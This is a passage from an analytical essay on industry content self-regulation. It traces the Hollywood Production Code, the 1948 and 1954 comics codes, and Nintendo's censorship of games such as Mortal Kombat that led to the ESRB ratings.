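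In June the association abolished the producers' jury and put Breen in charge of a new Production Code Administration. Member companies agreed not to release any film without a certificate, or seal, from the Administration. At the bishops' request, the association added a $25,000 fine for violations, but it never collected one. Maltby calls the fine window dressing, because trying to collect it would probably have broken antitrust law.

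The studios could enforce the code better through their theatres. Under the association's agreement, studio-owned theatres could not show a film without a seal, according to *The Moon Is Blue*, an article from the film channel Turner Classic Movies. In 1945, five studios had interests in 3,137 of the country's 18,076 theatres, or 17%, according to a Supreme Court opinion reproduced in part in Digital History's *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc*. Those theatres paid 45% of the rentals, meaning the distributors' share of ticket sales, that the eight leading distributors collected in the United States. The average theatre with a studio interest therefore paid them nearly four times as much in rentals as the average theatre without one.

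Outsiders had even less room in the big cities. The five studios were affiliated with at least 70% of the first-run theatres in the 92 cities with more than 100,000 people, and 38 of those cities had no independent first-run theatre. Harrison's Reports (1946), a trade paper, cited figures showing that first-run showings brought in between 70% and 94% of the city's rentals in 44 of the 49 cities with 100,000 to 200,000 people. These numbers come from the end of the period, but EBSCO's *Antitrust Rulings Force Film Studios to Divest Theaters* describes the same five companies as dominating the business in the 1930s.

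A producer without a seal could still sell to independent theatres, but would lose access to the richest part of the market. This penalty was much heavier than any the American chemical industry imposed under Responsible Care. It was also unusual because companies bound by the code owned the theatres that shut out unsealed films. Three large distributors, Columbia, Universal and United Artists, had no theatres and depended on those of their competitors. The five theatre owners had their own reason to comply, since a boycott could empty their theatres, as Warner Bros. had found in Philadelphia.

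Small producers and travelling showmen went on exhibiting films that openly broke the Code, often disguised as warnings against vice. But they served a fringe audience, and for over thirty years almost every film from a large American studio followed the rules.

Obeying the code also cost producers less than they had feared. RKO's *Little Women*, released in November 1933, became one of the year's biggest successes, and the company's head of distribution concluded that the public was "hungry for something clean and wholesome". Neighbourhood theatres led a recovery in ticket sales from late 1934, and the child star Shirley Temple was the top attraction until 1938. The economy was recovering too, so clean films don't explain all of the increase. Still, Metzger's poor results in Portland were a bad guide to what the whole industry would earn from clean pictures, because when every studio made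 them, customers who wanted something racier had few other places to go.

Breen made himself useful to the studios as well as feared. His staff commented on scripts within 72 hours. Their only formal power was to refuse a seal to a finished film, so until then they had to negotiate. Writers left in lines they expected to lose to bargain for others. Filmmakers also learned to imply what they could not show, in ways that adults understood and children missed.

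### What the Code kept off the screen

The Code forbade "sex perversion", which its administrators understood to include any suggestion of homosexuality. It also forbade "miscegenation", which by 1934 meant sexual relationships between black and white people. Millions of Americans therefore almost never saw relationships like their own in a mainstream film. Studios had agreed in 1927 not to show childbirth or mention venereal disease, and the Code kept similar restrictions. In *Dead End* (1937), the main gangster's former sweetheart is evidently ill, and her cough lets the audience suppose she has tuberculosis.

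Breen's office policed more than sexual morality. It blocked a Warner Bros. film about Nazi concentration camps, citing a rule against showing other countries' institutions in an unfavourable light. It suggested that RKO replace the word "capitalist" with "lunatic" in *Winterset*. Breen saw nothing sinister in rejecting stories about dishonest police officers or a villainous senator. His private letters to Catholic allies were full of anti-Semitic abuse of the men who ran the studios.

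Maltby warns against blaming the Code for all of Hollywood's timidity. In 1936 MGM dropped a film of Sinclair Lewis's *It Can't Happen Here*, a novel about fascism in America, after paying $200,000 for the rights. Maltby attributes the decision to business, because the studios needed foreign governments to let their films in, though Lewis treated it as a question of free speech. Foreign requirements also affected small details: married couples slept in single beds on screen because a British censor required it. In Maltby's view, the Code resulted from the industry's desire to sell the same film to everybody.

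That is fair, but a common rule still has a drawback. If one studio had refused to film an interracial romance, another could have made it. Once all of them refused, audiences could find such films only on the fringe of the industry. Because all the studios followed it, the Code was effective against films that would have done good as well as films people found harmful. In 1938 the Justice Department made a similar complaint, alleging that the large studios used the Code to censor the whole industry and to discourage smaller companies from competing with bolder films.

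### How the Code came apart

The Justice Department's case took ten years, and its main target was the studios' theatres. In 1946 a lower court thought it unnecessary to make the studios sell them, at least until competitive bidding for films had been tried, according to the ruling printed in Motion Picture Herald (1946). The Supreme Court went further in *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc* (1948), decided on May 3, and the studios had to give up their theatre chains. The theatres' buyers had never promised to show only films with a seal.

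The threat of censorship weakened soon afterwards. The justices had remarked in the Paramount opinion that they had "no doubt" the First Amendment protected films, and in 1952 they made this the law. New York had withdrawn the licence of *The Miracle*, a short film by the Italian director Roberto Rossellini that some people thought mocked the Nativity. The court unanimously ruled for its distributor and overturned the 1915 decision. State boards survived for some years, but the studios had much less reason to censor their own films to keep the government from doing so.

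Television gave studios a reason to break the Code. It kept people at home for free, and broadcasters followed a code even stricter than Hollywood's. To win customers back, studios needed to show something broadcasters would not. Foreign films, which did not follow the Code, were already doing so.

United Artists tested the Code's remaining force with *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy about a young woman who talks frankly about her virginity while two men try to seduce her. The producer and director Otto Preminger had a Broadway hit with it in 1951. Breen's office rejected the film script for treating seduction lightly. United Artists, which was financing the film, then deleted the clause in Preminger's contract that required a seal. When the association's board turned down an appeal in 1953, the company resigned its membership and released the film without a seal.

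Some theatre chains cancelled their bookings, but by the end of June three national chains had agreed to show the film. Cardinal Spellman of New York denounced it, the Legion of Decency condemned it, and Kansas, Maryland and Ohio banned it. It had cost about $400,000, not counting fees that Preminger had agreed to defer, and it earned $3.5 million in rentals in the United States and Canada, almost nine times its budget. TCM puts the domestic figure at $4 million. A distributor's advertisement in Motion Picture Daily (1953) claimed over $8.5 million from more than 3,300 theatres in 21 weeks, but that total includes the theatres' share. The advertisement also claimed that the film had taken 81% more than the western *High Noon* in the same 68 cities.

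The Paramount decision explains only part of this. Studio-owned chains could not have taken *The Moon Is Blue* before 1948, but a film had already succeeded without a seal while the studios still owned their theatres. Howard Hughes, a wealthy independent producer, put *The Outlaw* into general release that way in 1946, and it made money. By 1953 the court decisions, television and a weaker Legion were all working against the code, and nobody can say how *The Moon Is Blue* would have done with only one of them. United Artists also had less to lose than most, since it had never owned a theatre chain.

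The Code lasted another fifteen years. The association relaxed it section by section, giving way to films that people were already paying to see. In 1956 the association permitted stories about interracial relationships, adultery and prostitution. The ban on stories about homosexuality lasted longer, and the British film *Victim*, which confronted prejudice against gay men, still broke the rules in 1961. That year the association gave *The Moon Is Blue* the seal it had refused eight years earlier.

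Members also found ways to break the Code while appearing to keep it. Columbia's agreement forbade it to distribute films without a seal but did not mention subsidiaries, so in 1956 it bought an importer of foreign films and used it to release the French film *And God Created Woman*. United Artists bought an importer two years later, and within a decade all the large studios were distributing foreign art films. In 1966 MGM released *Blowup*, to which the Code's administrators had refused a seal, under an invented name, Premier Productions, instead of through a separate company.

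The code's gradual collapse suggests that an industry's limit can survive for some time after the pressure behind it has gone. By 1953, studio ownership of theatres and the threat of censorship had both largely disappeared, but most studios still submitted scripts out of habit, caution or a wish to avoid trouble. They no longer punished companies that broke the code, however, and each profitable film released without a seal made it easier to release the next.

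Jack Valenti, who took over the association in 1966, opposed the Code and wanted to classify films by age. That year Warner Bros. released *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* on condition that theatres admit under-16s only with a parent or guardian. From November 1, 1968, the association rated films G, M, R or X, and theatres were supposed to turn away anyone under 16 from X films. The ratings abandoned Lord's premise that a cinema could not choose its audience, which had been the reason for holding every film to one standard.

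## Why did the comics code bind publishers who disliked it?

The comics code bound publishers who disliked it because, after 1954, the wholesalers who supplied newsstands stopped handling most comics without a seal. From 1955, most publishers sent every page to a censor before printing it. Many of them had abandoned an earlier code, adopted in 1948, and had still been able to sell their comics on newsstands. Comic book publishers did not own the newsstands where children bought their comics, unlike Hollywood's studios, which owned many of the theatres that refused films without a seal.

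By 1954 publishers were selling about 1.2 billion comic books a year, mostly to children, at ten cents each, according to the Library of Congress (2022). About a quarter were crime or horror comics, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955) put the share at a fifth. It also summarised some of the stories. In one, a woman kills her drunken husband with an axe, hides the pieces of his body in his liquor bottles and returns the bottles for a refund.

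### How a comic reached the newsstand

Thirteen national distributors handled comic books. They often advanced publishers part of the expected sales revenue, and they decided how many copies each local wholesaler would get. Printers shipped the comics to about 950 independent wholesalers and to 400 branches of the American News Company. The wholesalers packed them into mixed bundles with other magazines for roughly 100,000 newsdealers, who paid for the whole bundle and got credit for unsold copies they returned.

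If a wholesaler refused a comic, its publisher usually had no other way to sell it in that city. Shooter (2011), in *Comic Book Distribution*, draws on what an editor at DC Comics told him in the mid-1960s, when almost every independent wholesaler had a local monopoly. Newsdealers had much less power. Some told senators that they had to take crime and horror comics to get the best-selling magazines, much like block booking in film, but the distributors denied it.

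### The code that publishers could ignore

Thirty-five publishers formed a trade association in May 1947. Its first president was George Delacorte, whose company, Dell, was the largest comics publisher. In March 1948, Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist, announced that comic books had influenced every delinquent or disturbed child his clinic had studied. Other experts objected that he did not explain his methods and relied on a few extreme cases, but several cities were already acting against comics. Detroit's prosecutors judged that 48 titles broke the law, and distributors withdrew them.

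The association announced a code of six rules on July 1, 1948. The rules prohibited, for example, scenes of sadistic torture and drawings of women wearing less than an ordinary bathing suit. But by then only 12 publishers, which produced less than a third of all comics, belonged to the association or accepted its rules, according to *The "Red-Hot Thrill"*, a chapter of Mitchell's (1982) thesis on the campaign against comics. Another 23 had left, including Dell, Harvey and the company that became Marvel.

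The remaining members paid up to $100 per title for a review, and from 1949 they printed a seal on the comics that passed. The seal appeared on early issues of *Tales from the Crypt*, a horror comic from EC, a small company run by William Gaines. EC and another publisher, Avon, later resigned rather than meet the standards. By 1950 the association could no longer afford to review anything. The three publishers that were still members in 1954 were printing the seal on comics that no outsider had checked.

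Public anger continued after the code came out. In December 1948, pupils at a Catholic school in Binghamton, New York, burned about 2,000 comics and other magazines, and schools elsewhere copied them. The legal threat was weaker. In March 1948 the Supreme Court had struck down a New York law against magazines made up of crime stories, which also undid similar laws in 18 other states. Los Angeles County then banned the sale of crime comics to children, but a court overturned the ban in December 1949. The association stopped its reviews soon afterwards. The timing is weak evidence, but it fits the theory of Maxwell and his colleagues that an industry restrains itself when it expects a law.

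Wholesalers sometimes refused particular comics in these years, but they do not seem to have asked for the seal. They did complain about EC, so often that its distributor, Leader News, made Gaines submit his comics to the distributor's own censor, a lawyer and the son of its president. The censor paid most attention to covers because wholesalers could judge those without opening the comic. He had EC remove a meat cleaver from the head of a walking corpse.

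### Dell's own standard

Dell published no crime, horror, war or romance comics, while its rivals sold all four, but it had refused to join the association. In *Testimony of Mrs. Helen Meyer, Vice President, Dell Publications*, given to the Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency in April 1954, Meyer feared that crime publishers would use Dell as an "umbrella". Newsdealers had no time to read every comic, she said, so a shared seal would make Dell's look no different from the rest and would mislead parents.

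Her worry was reasonable, given that the seal did end up on EC's horror comics. Responsible Care later offered dirty chemical companies similar cover.

Meyer said that Dell published 15% of the industry's titles but made about 32% of its sales. Other figures roughly support her. Dell sold over 25 million comics a month, which would be 37% of the Senate committee's conservative estimate of monthly circulation in 1953, or 28% of a higher estimate from the trade magazine *Printers' Ink*. The average Dell comic sold 800,000 copies, while most crime and horror comics sold fewer than 250,000.

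Dell's restraint seems to have cost it very little. Meyer did not regard horror comics as competition and doubted that they made money. Dell also depended on characters it did not own, such as Donald Duck and Bugs Bunny, and she told the senators that Walt Disney and the other owners would not have let the company use them badly. Dell's restraint was therefore partly its own policy and partly a condition of its most valuable licences.

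Nothing suggests that Dell's example influenced its rivals. A citizens' committee in Cincinnati rated comic books every year for their effect on children. Between October 1950 and 1953, the share of titles it found suitable fell from 67% to 54%, and the share it found "very objectionable" rose from 6% to 14%. The committee attributed the change to new horror, war and mystery comics. Its ratings depended on its reviewers' taste and gave a Dell title that sold a million copies the same weight as an obscure one. Even so, a rival imitating Dell would not have had Donald Duck, whereas a horror comic needed no famous characters.

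Dell's refusal to join cannot be the main reason the first code failed, because Dell stayed out of the second code too, and that one worked. Its absence may still have made a shared limit harder to establish. Henry Schultz, the association's lawyer, blamed the first code's failure entirely on the departure of the larger publishers. The Senate committee agreed that when publishers of wholesome comics go without a seal, careless publishers can do the same without attracting notice.

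### What was different in 1954

In the spring of 1954 Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, a book attacking comics, and the Senate subcommittee held hearings in New York. Gaines told the senators that a cover showing a severed head and a bloody axe was in good taste for a horror comic, and the *New York Times* put the story on its front page. In a Gallup poll released that November, 70% of respondents blamed teenage crime partly on comic books.

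Some distributors acted before there was a code. Independent News, which had the same owner as DC Comics, decided to stop handling borderline titles when the inquiry came to New York, according to *Testimony of Harold Chamberlain, Circulation Director*. Many wholesalers refused EC's comics. Gaines called a meeting of publishers, hoping they would pay for research on whether comics caused delinquency and fight the critics together. Instead, the nine who came began by voting to ban the words "crime", "horror" and "terror" from titles, and Gaines walked out.

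Comics publishers formed the Comics Magazine Association of America in September. By December, 28 of the country's 31 publishers had joined, according to Mitchell's chapter *"Operation Clean-Up" and After*. Dell, EC and Gilberton stayed out. Gilberton adapted novels as *Classics Illustrated* and denied that its products were comic books. The association hired Charles Murphy, a New York magistrate, to run its Comics Code Authority. He took the job on condition that members drop their horror comics, and they cancelled 35 titles before the code had been written.

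According to the historian Amy Kiste Nyberg, who wrote the standard account of the code, wholesalers handled only approved comics, apart from those of Dell and *Classics Illustrated*. John Goldwater, the association's president and a publisher of Archie Comics, had said that distributors would not block comics without the seal, because doing so might be illegal.

The Senate committee had thought it impractical to expect some 1,350 wholesale businesses to read and judge what they delivered. The seal made reading the comics unnecessary, since a driver could see it on the cover. Wholesalers also had little reason to defend an unapproved comic, because they earned money from hundreds of other magazines and a single horror title could bring a complaint from a parents' group or a visit from the local prosecutor.

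### How the review worked

Publishers paid to have their comics reviewed before printing. The process went as follows:

1. The publisher sent Murphy's office the original artwork for each story.
2. Murphy and five reviewers checked the drawings, captions and dialogue against the code's 41 rules, and told the publisher what to change.
3. They approved the corrected artwork page by page and kept a copy on microfilm.
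4. The publisher printed the comic with the seal on its cover.
5. Several months later the office compared the printed issue with the microfilm to catch any alterations.

Members had promised to accept Murphy's decisions. By late December 1954 his staff had reviewed 400 issues, rejected 126 stories and made publishers replace 5,656 panels, about 14 per issue. The staff objected most often to how artists had drawn women.

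The rules went well beyond gore. Good had to triumph over evil "in every instance", and no story could encourage disrespect for the police, judges or government officials. Stories could not include vampires, werewolves or the walking dead, or make divorce appear desirable. The code also banned advertisements for knives, but the reviewers missed some. In February 1955 Wertham appeared before a New York legislative committee with a bullwhip and a throwing knife that he had ordered through an approved comic.

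The share of comics to which the Cincinnati committee had no objection fell from 41% in 1954 to 37% in 1955, then rose to 57% in 1956. That year the committee objected at least in part to 105 of the 203 comics with the seal, but to only 10 of the 65 without it. Dell probably accounts for most of that difference. Its private standard satisfied these critics better than the industry's shared standard did, though other publishers had not adopted it.

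The code did not prevent new laws. By July 1955, a dozen states had banned some kinds of comics or restricted their sale to minors. But according to *Seal of Approval*, Gravett's review of Nyberg's book of the same name, most such efforts nationwide failed to pass or did not last. Congress passed no law against comics, and the senators had said from the start that they did not want censorship.

### Why EC could not stay out and Dell could

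Gaines tried to satisfy the wholesalers without joining the association. In September 1954 he cancelled his crime and horror comics and promised a "clean, clean line". He put the cost at $250,000 a year. He told the press that this was what parents seemed to want, but he told his young readers that, because of hysterical and unfounded charges, it was a "miracle" if the issue in their hands had reached the newsstand.

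The distributors still refused to carry EC's comics without the seal. Near the end of the year Gaines joined, saying his only other choice was to close his offices. Even then many sellers avoided his comics, and he quarrelled with Murphy for ten months. He resigned on October 25, 1955, and gave up comic books. He kept *Mad*, a humour title that was outside the code because he had turned it into a magazine.

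After Dell stayed out of the code, Delacorte complained that people were taking the missing seal as a sign that his comics were bad, so in March 1955 Dell began printing a "Pledge to Parents" that its trademark guaranteed "only clean and wholesome entertainment". Wholesalers accepted the pledge because they knew that Dell's comics did not provoke complaints, and because a wholesaler that refused them would have lost about a third of its comic book sales. Gilberton had another advantage because *Classics Illustrated* had its own racks, which the comics journalist Maggie Thompson describes from childhood memory in *Maggie's World* (2017).

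One of the last quarrels between Gaines and Murphy concerned "Judgment Day", a story against racial segregation. An astronaut visits a planet where orange robots discriminate against blue ones, and in the final panel he takes off his helmet, showing that he is black. Nyberg has found at least three versions of the dispute. Gaines said the reviewers rejected the sweat on the astronaut's face under the rule against ridiculing any race, and that Murphy gave way when Gaines threatened to sue. In a second account, Gaines printed the story with the seal but without approval. Gaines's business manager said Murphy objected to the robots because he believed that only humans had been given the power to think.

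If Gaines's version is right, a reviewer used a rule against racism to censor an attack on racism. In all three versions, a publisher had to fight to print one of the more serious stories in American comics. Such losses are easy to overlook because the stories that publishers never attempted left no record. Reviewers approved only what suited the youngest readers, the same premise Father Lord had applied to films. The publisher Lev Gleason claimed in 1949 that adults bought 40% to 60% of comics. He was defending his own crime titles and may have exaggerated, but the code left adult readers with few comics made for them.

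### How much the industry shrank

Mitchell's figures show a fall of about a fifth, from 364 titles in July 1954 to 293 in May 1956. The online history *Newsstand Period 1922* reports a much steeper fall, from 650 titles in 1954 to 300 in 1955. Its 1954 figure is close to the 676 titles the Senate committee listed for that spring. The committee's list may include comics that came out only occasionally, which would explain part of the gap with Mitchell's figure. *Printers' Ink* estimated that monthly sales fell from a peak of 90 million copies in 1953 to 50 million in July 1955 and 40 million by the end of that year.

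Several publishers besides EC closed or left comics during the decade. *American Comic Book Chronicles* names two important ones, St. John and Magazine Enterprises, which issued their last comics in 1958. Nyberg attributes these closures partly to the code and partly to television and trouble among distributors. Sales were already falling before the association existed, so the code did not cause the whole decline. It did the most damage to companies that specialised in what it banned.

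### New routes to the reader

Marvel's 1971 Spider-Man issues are the best-known act of defiance against the code. According to Recess' *The Comics Code*, the censors refused a story about drug abuse because it had to show drug abuse, so the writer and editor Stan Lee published it without the seal. Nyberg's less dramatic account, based on the association's files, is that Marvel asked permission and was refused, but its request led the association to review the whole code. Members had drafted a looser version by December 1970, months before the issues came out.

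The revised code, which Marvel's request had helped bring about, took effect on February 1, 1971. It relaxed the rules on crime and allowed horror comics again, but still banned the word "horror" from titles. On the same day, the association called a special meeting to reprimand Marvel, whose representative promised that, after the three Spider-Man issues, the company would publish nothing without the seal. The controversy over those issues led the association to add rules for depicting drugs. Marvel remained a member for another thirty years.

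Underground comics had already shown that artists could ignore the code if they did without newsstand sales. From the mid-1960s, these comics dealt with sex, drugs and politics and sold mainly through shops serving the counterculture. Their audience was small, and mainstream publishers did not need to compete for it.

Specialist comic shops made a much larger difference. Distributors who handled only comics supplied these shops without going through the general wholesalers, an arrangement the trade calls the direct market. The shops did not require a seal, so new publishers could sell comics for adults without joining the association. By the late 1970s only Archie, DC, Harvey and Marvel were still active members. Some of them skipped the review by creating separate imprints for the specialist shops, much as Columbia had done with its film subsidiary.

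The code's history suggests that it bound publishers only where the businesses that distributed or sold their comics insisted on its seal. EC disliked the code as much in 1950 as in 1954, but it could leave the first association because wholesalers did not ask for that association's seal. Publishers in the 1980s were no braver than EC's publisher, William Gaines, but they had shops that would sell their comics without the seal.

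Starting in 1982, the members argued over another revision. Archie was content with the 1971 rules, while DC called them an embarrassment and considered dropping the seal. In 1989 they agreed on a set of general principles, with detailed guidelines that the association kept secret. By then comics were disappearing from ordinary shops, so the seal affected fewer sales. Marvel left in 2001 and began rating its own comics. DC announced in January 2011 that it would stop using the seal, and Archie soon did the same.

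## Did Nintendo's limits on violence change the games industry?

Comics publishers had to satisfy wholesalers, and in the late 1980s console game publishers had to satisfy Nintendo. The Japanese company made the leading console, sold its own games for it, and decided which other companies' games would run on it. Its content rules covered most of the American market until Sega, a rival console maker with looser standards, caught up.

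### Ten rules and a security chip

Nintendo launched its first home console in the United States in 1985. Each console and game cartridge contained a patented security chip, so other companies needed a licence to make games for it. By 1993 about 70 publishers had one. Howard Lincoln, then senior vice-president of Nintendo of America, described the arrangement to a Senate hearing that December. *The Ratings Game, Part 2* (2021), an edited transcript of the hearing, notes in a footnote that the chip also guaranteed Nintendo a royalty on every game, so the company would have wanted this control even if it had cared nothing about violence.

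Tanooki Site's *Nintendo's Era of Censorship* reprints the company's content rules from about 1994. Nintendo would not approve games with sexual content, "random, gratuitous, and/or excessive violence", graphic deaths, profanity, religious symbols, illegal drugs, alcohol or overt political statements, among other things. Its staff applied the rules closely. Publishers put clothes on a nude statue in *Super Castlevania IV* and turned smuggled opium into smuggled bananas in *Final Fantasy Legend II*. Game manuals could not mention killing, so enemies were "defeated" and players had "tries" or "chances" instead of lives.

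Nintendo did not always apply its limits consistently. Liam Grealy's *Nintendo Content Policy* recounts how the developer Douglas Crockford adapted the comedy *Maniac Mansion* for Nintendo. The company objected to a swimsuit calendar but left in the option to microwave a hamster.

Nintendo also policed packaging and advertising. It initially rejected *Lethal Enforcers*, a shooting game that came with a plastic revolver called the "Justifier", and demanded a new name for the gun. On the morning of the hearing, Lincoln discovered that a licensee had run an advertisement reading "They've got a bullet with your name on it!" He told the senators that the company would be breaking its licence if it did not withdraw the advertisement.

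Nintendo wrote its rules alone and, according to Grealy, not in response to any particular panic, whereas Hollywood's studios wrote their code together under threat of censorship. Lincoln said that Nintendo was selling games to children and did not want its name on violent or pornographic ones. Nintendo risked little by keeping the rules while it held over 90% of the console market, as it did around 1990, because publishers who disliked them had almost nowhere else to go. By 1993 Sega's Genesis console had roughly caught up, and many publishers were making games for both companies' consoles.

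### Two versions of Mortal Kombat

*Mortal Kombat*, a hit arcade game of 1992, shows digitised images of real actors fighting. The winner can finish off the loser with a "fatality", such as tearing out the heart or pulling off the head with the spine attached. Acclaim, which had the home rights, released the game for both companies' consoles on September 13, 1993.

Lincoln and Minoru Arakawa, the president of Nintendo of America, discussed at length whether to allow the blood, and Lincoln decided against it. Acclaim replaced the blood with something like sweat and toned down the fatalities. Accounts differ on the substitute's colour, which Tanooki Site gives as grey and Grealy as white, while Lincoln remembers green.

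Sega's version of Mortal Kombat hid the blood and the original fatalities behind a cheat code that soon became common knowledge. Because the game showed no blood by default, it carried Sega's middle rating, for players aged 13 and over. The code therefore let Sega sell a bloody game to young teenagers under a rating meant for a milder one. Tom Kalinske, who ran Sega of America, later said, without mentioning the code, that the company had released the game "in its original form" with a clear rating for mature audiences.

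Sega's version of *Mortal Kombat* sold much better than Nintendo's, but nobody has published a reliable ratio. The highest estimate is from Kalinske, who says "I think we outsold the Nintendo version five-to-one" in Harris (2019), *Prologue and Part 1*, an oral history made for the industry's rating board. He was talking about his own product, 26 years later. Grealy puts Sega's sales at "over double" Nintendo's. Nintendo's executives give no number but do not dispute the result. Lincoln says "we got our clocks cleaned", and his colleague Don James says that nobody bought Nintendo's version. James was exaggerating, since Nintendo Life's *How Mortal Kombat Led to the Birth of E3 and the ESRB* says Nintendo's versions sold well, though far behind Sega's.

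Suppose that the two versions would have sold equally if both had included the gore. At two to one, Nintendo's version sold a third fewer copies than it would have, and at five to one, two-thirds fewer. Both estimates assume that total sales would have been the same, which is doubtful because the argument over the blood drew attention to the game. A magazine feature from December 1993, *NEW Mortal Kombat Codes & Tricks*, noted that Sega's rating system had given the game a lot of free publicity, and that angry Nintendo owners were "demanding blood".

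Gore was probably the main reason for the gap, though. Jeff Peters, who directed the Nintendo version, said in an interview quoted by Syfy that customers bought Sega's version for the gore and Nintendo's for its better graphics and play. If he is right, many people accepted worse graphics and play to get the gore. Players who owned only a Nintendo console would have had to buy a Genesis to play Sega's version, an expense that users switching chatbots don't face.

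Acclaim sold both versions, so sales on Sega's console could make up for some of what it lost on Nintendo's. Nintendo's rules controlled what Acclaim put on Nintendo cartridges but didn't affect what it sold for Sega.

### Sega's labels and the Senate's threat

Sega labeled violence instead of banning it. In June 1993 it set up the Videogame Rating Council, a panel of educators and psychologists that gave each game for Sega's consoles one of three ratings: GA for everyone, MA-13 for teenagers and adults, or MA-17 for games unsuitable for minors. According to Sega (1993), more than 90% of its games got a GA.

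Arthur Pober, who ran the council, also directed the advertising industry's children's review unit, and Sega and Nintendo both sat on its boards. He had heard in Washington that the government was looking at video games and had urged both companies to organise a shared rating system. Kalinske eventually agreed, but Lincoln told Pober that Nintendo would not join any group that Sega had created.

Sega had commercial reasons as well. By Kalinske's account, about 40% of its players were over 18, and he wanted to sell them adult games while still selling to children. Sega's figures on its players' ages were its own, and Nintendo disputed them.

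On December 9, 1993, senators Joseph Lieberman and Herbert Kohl held a hearing on violent games. They focused on *Mortal Kombat* and *Night Trap*, a Sega game with filmed actors in which the player tries to save young women from attackers who drain their blood. Lieberman wanted Sega to take *Night Trap* off the market.

Lincoln said that Nintendo had known it would lose money by cleaning up *Mortal Kombat*, and that thousands of young players had complained about the change. He also accused Sega of selling *Night Trap* without a rating and adding one only after people objected. Bill White, a Sega vice-president who had left Nintendo less than six months earlier, replied that Nintendo's own games were violent and carried no warning for parents. Lieberman told Lincoln that Nintendo had been "a damn sight better than the competition".

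The senators approved of Nintendo, but the proposed plan was closer to Sega's approach. That same morning, Sega, Atari, Wal-Mart, Toys "R" Us and others had announced plans to create an industry-wide rating system. Lincoln accepted the idea but warned that ratings alone might lead to "an open season on more violent games". Lieberman agreed that ratings were the least the industry could do and said he would prefer companies to remove the worst violence and sex. Kohl warned the companies that "if you don't do something about it, we will".

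Within about a week of the hearing, Toys "R" Us said it would stop selling *Night Trap*, and Sega withdrew the game from shops in January 1994. A hostile Senate and the loss of a large toy chain persuaded Sega to drop the game, which Nintendo's example had not done. The publicity increased sales before the withdrawal. Tom Zito, whose company developed the game, claimed to have sold 50,000 copies in the week after the hearing.

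### The rating board and Mortal Kombat II

In February 1994 Lieberman, Kohl and Senator Byron Dorgan introduced the U.S. Senate's *Video Game Rating Act of 1994* (1994), which would have set up a federal commission to oversee ratings. Lieberman said he would not pursue it if the industry produced an acceptable rating system of its own. This was a clear example of a regulatory threat, because the industry knew what it had to do to avoid the law.

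Twelve large companies, including Sega and Nintendo, formed a trade association, as Supermarket News' *Rating System Gets 2 Senators' Votes* reported. Sega offered its own rating system as the basis for a common one, but Nintendo and others refused to use a competitor's. The association instead created the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which began work in September 1994. The board rated games by age, from early childhood through Teen (13 and over) and Mature (17 and over) to Adults Only (18 and over), and added short content descriptions such as "blood and gore".

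*Mortal Kombat II* reached home consoles the same month. Nintendo let Acclaim keep the blood and the fatalities, and put a warning on the box that the game might not suit players under 17. According to Inverse, the game earned $50 million in its first week and sold six million copies on home consoles. This time, Nintendo's version outsold Sega's that year.

Nintendo had several reasons to relax its rules on violence. The planned rating system allowed it to sell a violent game without appearing to recommend it for children, and Tanooki Site and Grealy both link the change to the ratings board. But the board had barely opened when *Mortal Kombat II* went on sale, so Nintendo must have approved the gore before it could see whether the ratings worked. The sales of the first *Mortal Kombat*, which James, of Nintendo, called "a big learning experience", are a more direct explanation.

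Nintendo, which had refused to sell the gore, gave up its limit, and the industry adopted something closer to Sega's idea. Sega had labels before the industry did, which meets the simplest test of influence, but it deserves only limited credit. It had copied the idea from the film industry, Nintendo rejected its system by name, and the senators' bill would have made companies accept ratings whether or not Sega had tried them. Sega's main contribution was probably to show that a games company could run such a system and still sell violent games.

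Labelling also cost companies less than Nintendo's rules did. A publisher that accepted a Mature rating could still sell the same game to adults, and often to teenagers.

### Why the ratings held

Careless publishers would have had no reason to take part in a rating system if stores had kept selling unrated games. At a second hearing in March 1994, Wal-Mart, Toys "R" Us and the games chain Babbage's agreed to stock only games with ratings. Newsstand wholesalers had enforced the comics code in the same way, but the retailers accepted games rated for different ages. The console makers could also block games, because nobody could publish a game for their machines without a licence.

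Two rival rating systems disappeared. The computer software association had backed its own, which the senators liked less than the board's, and the console maker 3DO had let publishers rate their own games. 3DO left the console business around 1996, and by 1999 computer game publishers were using the board's ratings.

Adults Only was the one category that companies would not sell. Nintendo still states that it does not sell or license games with this rating, and Sony and Microsoft have kept the same policy for their consoles. Most large retailers would not stock these games either. The minimum age for Adults Only is 18, just a year above the 17 for Mature, but a publisher whose game receives the higher rating loses nearly all of its usual market.

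*Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* showed how much depended on that one year. The game, in which the player is a gang member in a fictional California, came out in 2004 with a Mature rating and became one of the best-selling games of its time. In June 2005 a player released a modification, nicknamed "Hot Coffee", that unlocked an interactive sex scene the developer, Rockstar, had disabled but left on the disc. On July 20 the board changed the rating to Adults Only.

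Large chains, including Wal-Mart, Target and Best Buy, took the game off their shelves. Its publisher, Take-Two, stopped making that version and let retailers either put Adults Only stickers on their stock or exchange it for a new version without the scene. The new version regained the Mature rating. Adults who wanted the original could no longer buy it in most shops, although no court or legislature had banned it.

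Publishers therefore have a strong reason to cut content from a game until it qualifies for a Mature rating. This leaves adults with fewer sexually explicit games, regardless of the rating board's intent. The limit on sex is also much tighter than the limit on violence, since players can murder pedestrians throughout *San Andreas* in either version.

### Could children still buy Mature games?

For years the ratings did little to stop minors from buying violent games. After two students killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began sending 13- to 16-year-olds into shops without a parent to try to buy Mature games. In 2000, six years after the ratings board opened, 85% of them succeeded. *FTC Survey*, from the Entertainment Merchants Association, the retailers' trade body, describes the industry as "unpleasantly surprised".

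| When the FTC sent shoppers | Share of minors able to buy a Mature game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| October 2005 to January 2006 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2009 | 20% |
| November 2010 to January 2011 | 13% |
| April to June 2012 | 13% |

The figures up to 2006 come from the FTC's report on its fourth survey, which covered 406 stores. In that survey, national chains sold Mature games to 35% of the young shoppers, while local and regional shops sold them to 63%. The 2008 result, from 253 stores, comes from Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games*, and the 2009 result comes from the FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009). The last two rows come from the reports the FTC issued in 2011 and 2013.

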